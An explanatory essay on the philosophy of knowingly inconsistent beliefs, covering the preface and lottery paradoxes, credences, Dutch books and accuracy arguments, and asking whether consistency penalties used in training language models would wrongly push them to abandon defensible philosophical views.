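# Knowingly inconsistent beliefs, and whether to penalise AI models for inconsistent philosophical views

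## Belief, confidence and consistency, and what a consistency penalty is

A set of beliefs is inconsistent when the beliefs cannot all be true. Philosophers, psychologists and decision theorists have long treated inconsistency as a mark of irrationality. Anyone with inconsistent beliefs is wrong about something and, on the usual view, ought to give up at least one of those beliefs after discovering the inconsistency. Some philosophers argue instead that a careful reasoner can believe several claims, know that they cannot all be true, and still have good reason to keep believing them all. The disagreement now matters outside philosophy because some AI researchers propose to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by rewarding them when their answers to related questions are consistent.

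Suppose a philosopher holds thirty views, such as that people have free will, that numbers exist, and that it is sometimes right to lie. She can defend each one, but she knows how often able philosophers have been wrong, so she also believes that at least one of the thirty is false. Her thirty-one beliefs cannot all be true. (This is a version of the preface paradox.) Now suppose that a language model gives the same thirty-one answers, and that its developers apply a consistency penalty, which lowers its reward whenever its answers contradict one another. The model could avoid the penalty by denying that any of its thirty views is false, or by abandoning one of them, and its reward would be the same whichever one it abandoned. It is unclear whether either change would make it a better philosopher.

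### The basic terms

Full belief is a yes-or-no attitude, the one we have "when we regard something as true" (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). A person might fully believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or fully believe that it isn't. A person who believes neither suspends judgement, in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*.

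Credence is degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person might have a credence of 0.99 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and only 0.7 that it has more inhabitants than Hobart. The Lockean thesis is a popular view of how belief relates to credence. It holds that believing a claim is rational exactly when a credence in it above some threshold, say 0.85, is rational. With that threshold, the person may believe the claim about the capital but not the one about Hobart. The thesis has critics, and Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, outlines several ways to challenge it.

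A set of claims is consistent if they could all be true together. "It rained in Paris on Monday" and "Paris was dry on Tuesday" are consistent. If the second claim were "all of France was dry on Monday", the set would be inconsistent. Consistent claims can all be false, as "Paris is in Spain" and "Rome is in Spain" are.

Conjunction closure is the rule that whoever believes A and believes B should believe "A and B". If you believe that Anna is at work and that Ben is at work, you should believe that they both are. If the philosopher applies this rule twenty-nine times to her thirty views, she ends up believing that all thirty are true, which contradicts her belief that at least one is false. Without the rule, no two of her beliefs need conflict. Her thirty-one beliefs may well form a minimally inconsistent set, which means that removing any one of them would leave beliefs that could all be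 true. Much of the formal work on full belief assumes closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys a family of frameworks that all require a rational person to believe whatever follows from her beliefs, and never to believe anything that entails a contradiction.

Probabilistic coherence is the matching requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. Having a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain tomorrow breaks those laws, since the two must add up to 1. So does having a higher credence in "A and B" than in A alone. Silva uses "probabilism" for the view that a person's degrees of confidence should fit some probability distribution.

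The mathematician Bruno de Finetti devised a classic test for coherence. Suppose a person treats her credences as fair prices for bets. If her credence is 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that credences are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

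We can now ask how the philosopher fares by each standard. Let her have a credence of 0.9 in each of her thirty views, and suppose for simplicity that the views are independent, so that learning that one is false would not change her confidence in the others. Her credence that all thirty are true should then be

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04,$$

and her credence that at least one is false should be about 0.96. These numbers obey the laws of probability perfectly, and no bettor can make a Dutch book against them. Yet all thirty-one exceed the threshold of 0.85. On the Lockean thesis she may fully believe every one of the thirty-one claims, and the claims are inconsistent. Coherent credences can therefore lie behind an inconsistent set of beliefs.

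Independence is a crude assumption here, because philosophical views depend on one another. If her thirty views were either all true or all false, her credence that at least one is false would be only 0.1. So her expectation of error depends on her judgment about how her views are related and how they might be wrong, as well as on the thirty credences.

The size of the set also matters. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the credence in it. At least one claim in an inconsistent set must be false, so a coherent reasoner's doubts across the set must add up to at least 1. Two claims that contradict each other therefore cannot both have credences above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.85, a coherent reasoner can believe every claim in an inconsistent set only if it contains at least seven claims, and thirty-one is well above that minimum.

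### Inconsistency that nobody has noticed

Unlike the philosopher, most people with inconsistent beliefs presumably don't know that their beliefs are inconsistent. Despite the interest in the subject, direct evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time was hard to find until Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?* reported two experiments from Princeton University.

In the first experiment, 500 American adults each answered one of four sets of three linked questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Some participants saw the questions in that order, so they answered about whales before being reminded that all mammals have hair. Others saw them in reverse. 20.5% of participants gave answers that could not all be true when the order kept the relevant knowledge out of mind, compared with 8% when the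 order brought it to mind. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent, which should have prevented many guesses from affecting the results.

The researchers then showed participants their three answers side by side and asked whether they wanted to change any. People whose answers were inconsistent were much more likely to say yes. About 70% of everyone who chose to revise an answer chose one that was responsible for an inconsistency.

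These people may have misread a question. The second experiment, with 274 participants, tested for this by adding questions that are easy to misread, such as "Do all ducks lay eggs?", "Do male ducks lay eggs?" and "Are male ducks ducks?" Someone who answers yes, no and yes probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and so has no inconsistent beliefs. Among people who gave inconsistent answers to questions like the duck ones, 8% attributed the inconsistency to their answers and 87% to their reading of the question. For questions like the whale ones, the figures were 42% and 56%.

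That is a real difference, but it also means more than half of the inconsistent answers about whales and similar subjects may have been misunderstandings, at least by the participants' own account. By the strict measure, about 8% of participants in the second experiment gave inconsistent answers, saw that something had to change, and said the fault was in their own answers. This is enough to show that people do hold inconsistent beliefs on dull subjects where they have no motive to deceive themselves, but not how common such beliefs are.

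Sommer and Lombrozo think inconsistency is common, because nobody can check every belief against every other. Mathematics supports their explanation, since checking whether a large set of credences is fully coherent is NP-complete (Dragonevskiy 2026, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*). This means that nobody knows a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the set. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found substantial incoherence in language models too. They asked models for forecasts about events built from stock-return data and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against each set of forecasts. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

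Nobody defends inconsistencies that result from oversight. For example, someone might believe that whales are mammals and that all mammals have hair, yet deny that whales have hair. The remedy is to consider the three beliefs together. A training method that made a language model do this would be welcome, and the philosophical dispute gives no reason to oppose it. But considering her thirty-one beliefs together would not change the philosopher's mind, since she already had the other thirty in mind when she formed the last. Hers is an acknowledged inconsistency, one that the reasoner has noticed, states openly and keeps for a reason. The dispute is about whether such reasons are ever good enough, and what happens to them when a training signal treats every inconsistency as an oversight.

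### What a consistency penalty is

A signal of this kind suits philosophy because developers have no answer key for a question such as whether insects are conscious. As the research organisation Epoch AI notes of conceptual subjects in general, the final answer is often contested. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld argues in *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure* that people who disagree about the answers often still agree about how answers to related questions should fit together, and computers can check much of that automatically.

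A consistency penalty is a training or scoring term that lowers a model's reward when its answers to related questions do not fit together. The general form comes from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that many separate training methods are instances of it. Developers choose the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big].$$

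Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training objective, such as how well the model predicts its training text. The $x$'s are a group of related questions and the $y$'s are the model's answers. The function $\phi$ scores how well the answers fit together. In the simplest version, the score is 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers the model might give, and $\lambda$ is a weight the developers choose. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the model's answers clash 40% of the time, the penalty is 0.2.

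The reason to add a consistency term is that ordinary training scores each answer separately, while consistency is a relation between answers. Dragonevskiy proves that more data will not always remove inconsistency. Suppose the training text is by two equally prolific authors with recognisable styles, one of whom asserts a claim while the other denies it. A model that has learned this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question resembles the first author's prose and 0.3 when it resembles the second's. These probabilities are exactly right as predictions of the text, but if we read them as the model's opinion about the claim, that opinion depends on the user's writing style.

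The formula also has to keep the ordinary objective, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing itself to anything. Pres and colleagues raise this problem, and add that they do not want language models to be perfectly consistent. Giving up an answer raises the total whenever the loss in $\mathcal{L}$ is smaller than the gain from removing the inconsistency. $\mathcal{L}$ can drop sharply when a model abandons a correct answer in arithmetic. On a contested philosophical question it may hardly change, so even a small $\lambda$ can be enough to make the model give up its answer.

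Penalties differ in what they compare. A paraphrase penalty compares answers to different wordings of the same question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a working example for systems that look up documents before they answer. The researchers wrote six versions of each query, sampled several answers to each version, and rewarded the model when answers to different versions were similar. They did not need to know the correct answers. Oesterheld applies a similar measure to philosophical material. He takes the squared difference between a model's average rating of an argument and its average rating of a reworded copy, and divides it by how much the model's ratings vary overall, so that a model cannot look consistent by rating everything alike.

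Other penalties compare yes-or-no answers to different questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label statements "true" or "false" without human help, and searched for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D).$$

$\mathcal{P}$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and $\mathcal{I}$ counts contradictions between pairs of labels, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both being labelled true. The weight $\alpha$ multiplies $\mathcal{P}$, whereas $\lambda$ multiplies the inconsistency term, so a small $\alpha$ has the same effect as a large $\lambda$. The researchers then trained the model on the best-scoring labels, from which most contradictions had already been removed.

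A probability penalty compares the credences that a model states. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to use the size of the best available Dutch book. For events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ to which the model assigns probabilities $p(E_i)$, the penalty is

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\,\min_{\omega}\,\sum_{i} b_i\big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

A bettor chooses stakes $b_i$, positive for a bet on an event and negative for a bet against it, with a total size of at most 1. $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, so $L(p)$ is the profit the bettor can guarantee. For our forecaster with 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain, $L(p)$ is 0.1 per unit staked. By de Finetti's theorem, it is zero exactly when the credences are coherent. We can compute it without knowing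 which outcome occurs.

The research organisation LawZero has proposed a related system called Scientist AI. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes it, the system would estimate how probable statements are, and its training objective would penalise probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 0.5 chance that a news source is careful, and puts the chance that a story is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.3 if it is not. Its probability for the story should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it gives 0.8 when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent and the training objective would penalise them.

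A model can give consistent answers across different wordings without being probabilistically coherent, and vice versa. A model that always assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, however the user phrases the question, passes every paraphrase test but is incoherent. If a model instead gives 0.7 and 0.3 in English, but 0.3 and 0.7 to the same questions in French, it is coherent within each language but fails the paraphrase test.

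The choice between yes-or-no answers and probabilities matters just as much for our philosopher. If we ask her thirty-one yes-or-no questions and score her answers as a single set, $\phi$ is −1. If we ask for her credences, she reports 0.9 thirty times and 0.96 once, and $L(p)$ is zero.

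## The case for knowingly holding inconsistent beliefs

Arguments for tolerating inconsistency usually begin with the preface of a book. Authors often thank their colleagues for help and take the blame for any remaining mistakes. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) noticed that some also say that there are mistakes. In his example, the preface to a mathematics textbook, R. L. Wilder excuses his colleagues from blame for the errors "to be found herein". Taking the blame is mostly good manners, but the admission that errors exist is often sincere, and it makes the author's beliefs inconsistent.

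### The preface paradox

Suppose an author makes claims $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in her new book. She has checked each one and believes it. She has also written books before, and readers found mistakes in them, among claims of which she had once been just as sure. So she believes that not everything in the new book is true. This amounts to believing that at least one of $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is false, and her beliefs are now

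$$s_1,\; s_2,\; \dots,\; s_n,\; \neg(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n).$$

They cannot all be true, and she knows this. But she has good grounds for each, because research supports the claims in the book and experience supports the claim in the preface. Makinson concludes that she is rational to believe statements she knows to be incompatible.

Makinson's second example is the one behind our philosopher with thirty views. He considers it rash to say "All my present philosophical views are correct", and playing safe to decline to say so. Someone who says that at least some of their views will turn out to be wrong is, in his words, "simply being sensible and honest", but their beliefs are inconsistent because they still hold every one of those views.

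If the author had said only that there might be errors, instead of that there are, her beliefs would be consistent, because a claim can be true even though she might have been wrong about it. Anyone who defends her also has to reject conjunction closure, because it would require her to believe that the whole book is true. Deductive cogency is the requirement that beliefs be both consistent and closed under logical consequence. Dellsén notes in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* that the preface paradox has led a number of philosophers to conclude that deductive cogency has "at best a very ..." in how we should think. Makinson himself suggested only tentatively that each of the author's beliefs is rational while the whole set is not.

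Credences make the author's position look quite ordinary, as they did the philosopher's. If the book contains 100 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.97 in each, her credence that it contains at least one error should be

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.952.$$

If the threshold for belief is 0.95, all 101 of her beliefs pass it, though the belief in the preface only just does. With a threshold of 0.96, the belief in the preface would fail, but it would pass that threshold if the book had 106 claims.

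This calculation assumes independence, as the one for the thirty views did. But Makinson's author made no such calculation. She relied on the record of her earlier books, which is evidence about the new one whether or not the new book's claims are independent.

### The lottery paradox and the Lockean thesis

Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle four years earlier, in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. The probability that ticket 1 lost is 0.99. If that is high enough for belief, it is rational to believe that ticket 1 lost, and the same is true for every other ticket. It is also rational to believe that one of the tickets won, which is inconsistent with the other 100 beliefs taken together.

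The puzzle comes from three principles: it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough, it is never rational to believe an outright contradiction, and it is rational to believe the conjunction of any claims that are each rational to believe. Kyburg kept the first two and gave up the third, later calling attachment to it "conjunctivitis".

The principle about probable claims is one half of the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, rejects the thesis but explains its appeal. If belief is just high confidence, we need not suppose that people have two systems for representing the world, beliefs and credences, competing to control what they do. The thesis also fits the thought that how confident a person should be, together with what she values, settles what she should believe.

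Anyone who accepts the Lockean thesis with a threshold below 1 has to accept that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. For any such threshold, there is a lottery large enough that each ticket's probability of having lost exceeds it, even though one ticket won. A threshold of 1 would avoid this, but then we could rationally believe only what we are certain of, which would exclude most of history, science and the news.

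Many philosophers find the lottery a weaker case than the preface, because they doubt that it is rational to believe that a particular ticket lost. We can be nearly certain of it, they say, but we should wait for the result before believing it. A similar doubt arises outside lotteries. Suppose that 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when all but one attack a guard. All we know about Vic is that he was in the yard. The probability that he took part is 0.99, yet it does not seem reasonable to blame him. It does seem reasonable if his aunt writes that she saw him join in, even if such reports are wrong more than one time in a hundred.

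Littlejohn uses this contrast to identify the kind of belief he has in mind. Someone who fears that Vic attacked the guard becomes upset that he did only once they believe it. The letter can reasonably bring about that change, but the statistics cannot, however large the yard. The contrast does not depend on the unfairness of blaming people on statistical grounds. Dutant and Littlejohn (2023), in *What is rational belief?*, describe a cage of 400 rabbits, all but one of them spotted, in which a rabbit has knocked over the food bowl. It was probably a spotted rabbit, but most of us would not be convinced that the plain one was innocent, even though fairness to the rabbits is not at issue.

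Foley agreed that we can know many of the claims in a carefully written book but cannot know, before the announcement, that a ticket has lost. He thought this difference showed only that knowledge requires more than rational belief does. On that view, the lottery beliefs are perfectly rational, and we are reluctant to state them flatly because we don't know them. The disagreement is hard to settle by comparing intuitions about lotteries, but the preface case does not depend on it. Almost everyone, including people who would never believe that a ticket had lost, would accept that an author can rationally believe a claim they have researched.

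### Christensen on what consistency would demand

David Christensen argues in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that leaving the admission of errors out of the preface would not help the author much. If her beliefs must be consistent and closed under conjunction, then since she believes every claim in the book, she must also believe that the book contains no errors. If every comparable book has contained some, she must believe that hers is the first that does not. Her evidence is strongly against this, and she would be arrogant to believe it.

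Christensen thinks that logic constrains rational thought through credences, which should obey the laws of probability, and that rationality does not also require full beliefs to be consistent. One might worry that deductive arguments would then lose their force, since we could rationally believe all the premises of a valid argument and still reject its conclusion.

Probabilistic coherence gives a good explanation of why a short proof from well-supported premises ought to convince us, while we may still disbelieve "everything in this book is true" even though it follows from the book's claims. In a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can be no greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of three premises must have a credence of at least 0.97 in the conclusion. For an argument with 100 premises, each at 0.97, the doubts add up to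 3, so the rule allows any credence in the conclusion.

This answer relies mainly on credences, so Christensen doubts that full belief matters much to the theory of rationality. Other defenders of inconsistency want to keep full belief central, and have looked for support in better examples and in the value of believing what is true.

### The quiz

Makinson's example has a weakness unrelated to closure. The author could say only that her book *probably* contains errors. Smith, in *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, imagines a reviewer who says that a book contains errors merely because it is long and ambitious. We would expect the reviewer to name some, and Smith sees no reason to expect less of the author. If a track record supports only "probably", the author has no inconsistent beliefs to defend.

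Dutant and Littlejohn avoid this difficulty with a case in which someone tells the believer about the error. In Smith's version, Anita takes a quiz with 100 questions on different subjects. She knows the subjects well and confidently believes every answer she gives, including that Sacramento is the capital of California. The quizmaster, whom she has no reason to doubt, then tells her that exactly one of her answers is wrong, but not which one. Should she stop believing that Sacramento is the capital of California?

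It seems not. She has just learned that 99 of her 100 answers are right, which is probably better than she expected. If she had expected to get three or four wrong, the news should make her more confident of each answer. So she keeps her answers and also believes the quizmaster, which gives her 101 beliefs that she knows are inconsistent. Even Smith, who defends a theory on which justified beliefs are always consistent, agrees that this can be rational, though he denies that it shows all 101 beliefs are justified.

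Dutant and Littlejohn support their verdict by comparing three situations involving a 200-question quiz that you take with nine equally gifted friends.

- **One known mistake:** you keep all your answers, knowing that exactly one of them is wrong.
- **Nine expected mistakes:** you learn that nine of the ten people made ten mistakes each and the tenth made none. You do not know which group you are in, and you keep all your answers.
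- **Suspension:** you learn the same thing about the ten people, and suspend judgement on all 200 questions.

They expect you to prefer one known mistake to nine expected ones. They also expect you to prefer keeping all 200 answers, with nine expected mistakes, to giving them all up, since each answer still has a 191/200 (0.955) probability of being right. If your preferences are transitive, you would rather keep a set of answers that you know contains a mistake than suspend judgement on everything.

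A defender of consistency could accept the whole ranking but deny that it settles what is rational, since we might sometimes prefer to have beliefs that we are not entitled to. Littlejohn challenges this reply with another example. You receive 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death, and you are 0.95 confident in each. The expected number of false reports is five, and if the letters are independent, you should be more than 0.99 confident that at least one is false. Littlejohn thinks you may still believe each letter, because otherwise we could believe very little of what people tell us. Now a reliable source tells you that exactly one letter was mistaken, and your confidence in each rises to 0.99. If rational beliefs must be consistent, you lose your entitlement to believe all the letters when you learn that they are more accurate than you thought.

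This is probably the most troubling example for the consistency requirement. Defenders of the requirement can say that being convinced of one error differs in kind from being almost sure of several, but they must then explain why the difference matters so much.

### What Anita would have to give up

Littlejohn also argues by elimination. He imagines a visitors' book in which each visiting friend writes an interesting fact, until the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. All the friends are equally trustworthy. You could make your beliefs consistent by refusing to believe the last entry, but that would be dogmatic, since you have as much reason to believe it as any other. You could believe the last entry and drop one or two of the others, but the choice would be arbitrary. Or you could believe nothing in the book, which would be far too sceptical.

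Another option is to believe every entry except the false one. This would be ideal, but you can't tell which entry is false. Littlejohn calls a theory that requires it "far too externalist", meaning that it makes rationality depend on facts the thinker cannot detect. In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant (2020) call such theories "spotty". Suppose, in their example, that you read a long series of clear letters in an eye test and the doctor then reports a single mistake. On a spotty theory, one of your beliefs about the letters would no longer be acceptable and the others still would be, although they all look the same to you.

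The sceptical option also has practical problems. Littlejohn and Dutant imagine a judge who learns, after years of trials, that she has convicted exactly one innocent person. If she must suspend judgement about everyone she convicted, and if punishment requires a justified belief in guilt, she ought to release them all, which looks like an overreaction. But many people would want her to reopen some cases, and Anita may want to check her answers too. Someone can keep a belief while looking for more evidence about it, so the examples do not show that people should do nothing about a known inconsistency.

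The argument by elimination is strongest when the evidence for every belief is about equally good. Smith points out that some of Anita's answers will have weaker support than others, and that some will be linked. Two answers that come from the same half-remembered book, for example, may both be wrong if either is, so neither is a good candidate for the only mistake. There may therefore be a principled way to choose which answers to drop. But Smith accepts that Anita could hardly work it out on the spot, and that a quick decision would be arbitrary.

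### The accuracy argument

The examples suggest that Anita does better by keeping her beliefs, but they leave "better" undefined. Easwaran (2015) defines it precisely in *Dr. Truthlove*. The title character cares only about believing truths and avoiding false beliefs. She gets $R$ points for each true belief, loses $W$ points for each false one, and gets 0 for any claim she does not believe. Her total is the sum of these scores.

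Suppose that the probability of a claim $p$ is $P(p)$. The expected score from believing it is

$$R\,P(p) - W\,(1 - P(p)).$$

Believing $p$ is better than not believing it when this is greater than 0. Rearranging gives

$$P(p) > \frac{W}{R+W}.$$

So the Lockean thesis follows from caring about truth, and the threshold depends on how bad it is to be wrong ($W$) compared with how good it is to be right ($R$). If $R = 1$ and $W = 19$, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Someone who minds error less will have a lower threshold and more beliefs. Easwaran takes this idea from William James, who argued in 1896 that how we weigh being right against being wrong is partly a matter of temperament.

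The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the claims are independent. Dr. Truthlove can therefore maximise her expected total by considering each claim separately and believing all those above the threshold. This procedure doesn't check whether the claims could all be true together, so it can leave her with inconsistent beliefs.

Easwaran's smallest example has three equally likely situations, which we can picture as a lottery with three tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 2/3 probability of having lost. Someone who believes of each ticket that it lost has two true beliefs and one false one, whichever ticket won, so she scores $2R - W$. If she held none of these beliefs, she would score 0. So if $W$ is less than $2R$, the inconsistent beliefs give her a higher score in every possible situation.

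The same calculation shows how much Anita would lose by each way of restoring consistency if $R = 1$, $W = 19$ and each answer is equally likely to be wrong.

| What Anita believes after the quizmaster's announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|
| All 100 answers, and that exactly one is wrong | 81 |
| All 100 answers, with no opinion about whether one is wrong | 80 |
| 99 answers chosen at random, and that exactly one of the 100 is wrong | 80.2 |
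| None of the answers, only that exactly one is wrong | 1 |

She would score 100 by dropping the one wrong answer, but she does not know which it is. If she drops an answer at random, she has a 1% chance of gaining 19 points and a 99% chance of losing 1. If she then follows conjunction closure, her position gets worse, because her 99 remaining answers and the quizmaster's announcement together imply that the answer she dropped is the wrong one. She would have to believe this, although its probability is only 0.01.

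Keeping all 100 answers is best as long as $W$ is below 99. If a false belief were more than 99 times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold would be above 0.99 and she should suspend judgement on all of them. Even then, she would have no reason to treat any one of them differently from the rest.

Easwaran still rules out some combinations of beliefs. His requirement, Strong Coherence, is that no alternative set of beliefs dominates a rational person's own. One set dominates another if it scores at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Anyone whose beliefs are dominated can work that out without learning anything new about the world.

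Believing a claim and its negation fails the test if $W$ is greater than $R$. One of the two beliefs must be true and the other false, so together they always score $R - W$, which is less than the 0 for believing neither. Believing that Anna is in Paris without believing that she is in France also fails. Replacing the first belief with the second would score the same if Anna is in Paris or outside France, and better if she is in Lyon. But Strong Coherence does not require a large set of beliefs to be consistent, or require people to believe the conjunction of two things they believe.

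Easwaran proves that a person's beliefs meet the requirement whenever some probability function gives every possible situation a chance above 0, puts every claim she believes above the threshold, and puts every other claim below it. Her beliefs then have the highest expected score by that function, so no other set can dominate them, since a dominating set would have a higher expected score. Credences like those of Makinson's author can therefore show that her beliefs are coherent in this sense. Easwaran does not need to suppose that she really has credences. He treats the probabilities as a device for summarising her beliefs, which reverses Christensen's order of importance.

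In *Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence* (2015), Easwaran and Branden Fitelson develop a version for someone who either believes or disbelieves every claim on some list. They require that no other set of judgements about those claims would make fewer mistakes than hers in some situation and more in none. This is equivalent to requiring that she have no group of judgements of which at least half are wrong in every situation and more than half are wrong in some. Consistent judgements always meet this condition, because there is a situation in which none of them is wrong. Some inconsistent judgements meet it too, including those in the quiz.

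Easwaran and Fitelson also show that a person is guaranteed to meet the weaker requirement if each of her judgements is more likely to be right than wrong on her evidence. Her beliefs may still be inconsistent, as the lottery shows.

The argument makes two assumptions an opponent could reject. One is that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members. Scoring beliefs one at a time in this way comes close to assuming that consistency has no value of its own. If there were a large bonus for having a completely true account of a subject, consistency could be worth the loss of some true beliefs, because an inconsistent set can never get the bonus. But if Anita drops one answer at random to make her set consistent, the 99 she keeps have only a 1% chance of all being true, so the bonus would have to exceed 80 points to make up for the 0.8 points she loses in expectation.

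The other assumption, that only truth matters, implies that we should believe that each lottery ticket lost, which many people find implausible. Dutant and Littlejohn keep the calculation but count a belief as good if it amounts to knowledge and bad otherwise. On their account, it is rational to believe a claim when it is likely enough that we can know it. We have no chance of knowing that a ticket lost before the announcement, so the lottery beliefs are irrational. Anita very probably knows each of her answers, so her beliefs are rational even though they are inconsistent.

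Smith doubts that this follows. Some philosophers have held that we know something only if we would not believe it if it were false. Anita would still have believed each of her answers if it had been wrong, so by that standard she knows none of them. Smith does not accept the standard, but it shows how much the verdict on the quiz depends on a disputed theory of knowledge. Easwaran's version does not depend on such a theory, but it has the drawback of permitting the lottery beliefs.

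### How large the set has to be

The accuracy argument permits inconsistency only in sets that are large enough for the threshold. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be claims that cannot all be true. The doubts about them must add up to at least 1, as with the philosopher's thirty-one claims, so their probabilities add up to at most $n-1$:

$$P(p_1) + P(p_2) + \dots + P(p_n) \le n - 1.$$

If every claim has a probability of at least $t$, the sum is at least $nt$. So all of them can reach the threshold $t$ only if

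$$t \le \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

A fair lottery with $n$ tickets reaches this limit, since each ticket loses with probability $(n-1)/n$. In terms of Easwaran's scores, the limit is $W \le (n-1)R$.

| Number of claims that cannot all be true | Highest threshold that all of them can reach | Largest $W$ for which this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | $R$ |
| 3 | 0.67 | $2R$ |
| 10 | 0.90 | $9R$ |
| 100 | 0.99 | $99R$ |

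If a claim must have a probability of at least 0.95 to be reasonable to believe, it takes at least twenty such claims to form an inconsistent set. The argument therefore does not allow people to contradict themselves whenever they like. Someone who finds that three of her beliefs conflict cannot reply that each is very probable, because at least one of them has a probability of 2/3 or less. Proof by contradiction still works for the same reason. If a few premises lead to a contradiction, we cannot reasonably be confident of them all.

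The limit applies to the smallest group of conflicting beliefs within a set, so adding ninety-seven unrelated beliefs to three that conflict does not make the three any more acceptable. Makinson's author and Anita are in a better position because if any one of their beliefs were removed, the rest could all be true, so the doubt can be spread thinly over the whole set. Philosophical paradoxes often involve fewer claims. The liar paradox, for instance, arises from only a handful, and anyone who wants to keep them all needs a different argument.

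### Whether there is any reason to be consistent

Niko Kolodny takes a more radical view, finding no satisfactory reason to value consistency in itself. In a passage that Daoust (2020) quotes in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, Kolodny says that formal coherence "may as soon lead one away from, as toward, the true". A consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. He thinks we should care about believing what our evidence makes likely. On his view, someone who believes both a claim and its negation is at fault because her evidence cannot support both, and the inconsistency is only a sign of that fault.

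One reply to Kolodny's doubt uses the accuracy argument. Believing a claim and its negation scores $R - W$ in every situation, and believing neither scores 0. If a false belief loses more points than a true one gains, we have a reason to avoid the contradictory pair whatever the evidence is. Daoust thinks this answers only part of the doubt, because it shows that we ought not to have certain inconsistent beliefs but not that every consistent alternative has something in its favour.

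If $R = 1$ and $W = 19$, someone who believes both that a bridge is safe and that it is not scores −18. She can become consistent by giving up both beliefs, which raises her score to 0, by giving up only the false one, which raises it to 1, or by giving up only the true one, which lowers it to −19. A penalty based only on contradictions would reward all three changes equally.

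## The case that rational beliefs must be consistent

On the traditional view, anyone who discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent has to change at least one of them. *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability* (Olin 2002) calls this "the conservative position". Much ordinary reasoning seems to presuppose it. In Olin's example, someone believes that Pierre is a politician, that all politicians sometimes lie, and that Pierre never lies. A critic can show her that she is mistaken without knowing anything about Pierre. This criticism would fail if she could answer that she had always expected some of her beliefs to be false. Proof by contradiction would also fail if mathematicians were willing to accept the contradiction and keep the assumption that led to it. Planning draws on many beliefs at once, and an engineer can't design a bridge to fit a hundred measurements that can't all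 be right.

Probabilities explain some of this without a consistency requirement. Three conflicting claims cannot all be very probable, so Pierre's admirer has to give something up, and the engineer can allow for errors in her measurements. But it is harder to say how someone with a large inconsistent set of full beliefs should reason from them. Defenders of such sets usually reject only conjunction closure. In *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, Lissia and Sprenger (2024) prove that this is not enough, because modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B", causes the same trouble.

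Suppose an author believes each of the three claims in her very short book, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, but also believes that at least one of them is false. In classical logic, that last belief is equivalent to "if $s_1$ is true, then if $s_2$ is true, $s_3$ is false". Since she believes $s_1$, she infers that if $s_2$ is true, $s_3$ is false. Since she also believes $s_2$, she infers that $s_3$ is false, which contradicts her belief in $s_3$. She reaches this contradiction without ever joining two beliefs with "and", and the same steps work for a book with a hundred claims. Anyone who defends the author therefore has to restrict modus ponens too. That makes it less clear what full belief is for, since we usually take claims to be true so that we can reason from them.

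### Makinson's answer to his own paradox

Makinson kept a version of the consistency requirement. He pointed out that we assess whole positions, such as a person's position on immigration, as well as single beliefs. A rational position requires more than that each belief in it is rational. The preface shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, which is surprising but not paradoxical. We get a paradox only if we mistake this for a proof that the whole set is rational.

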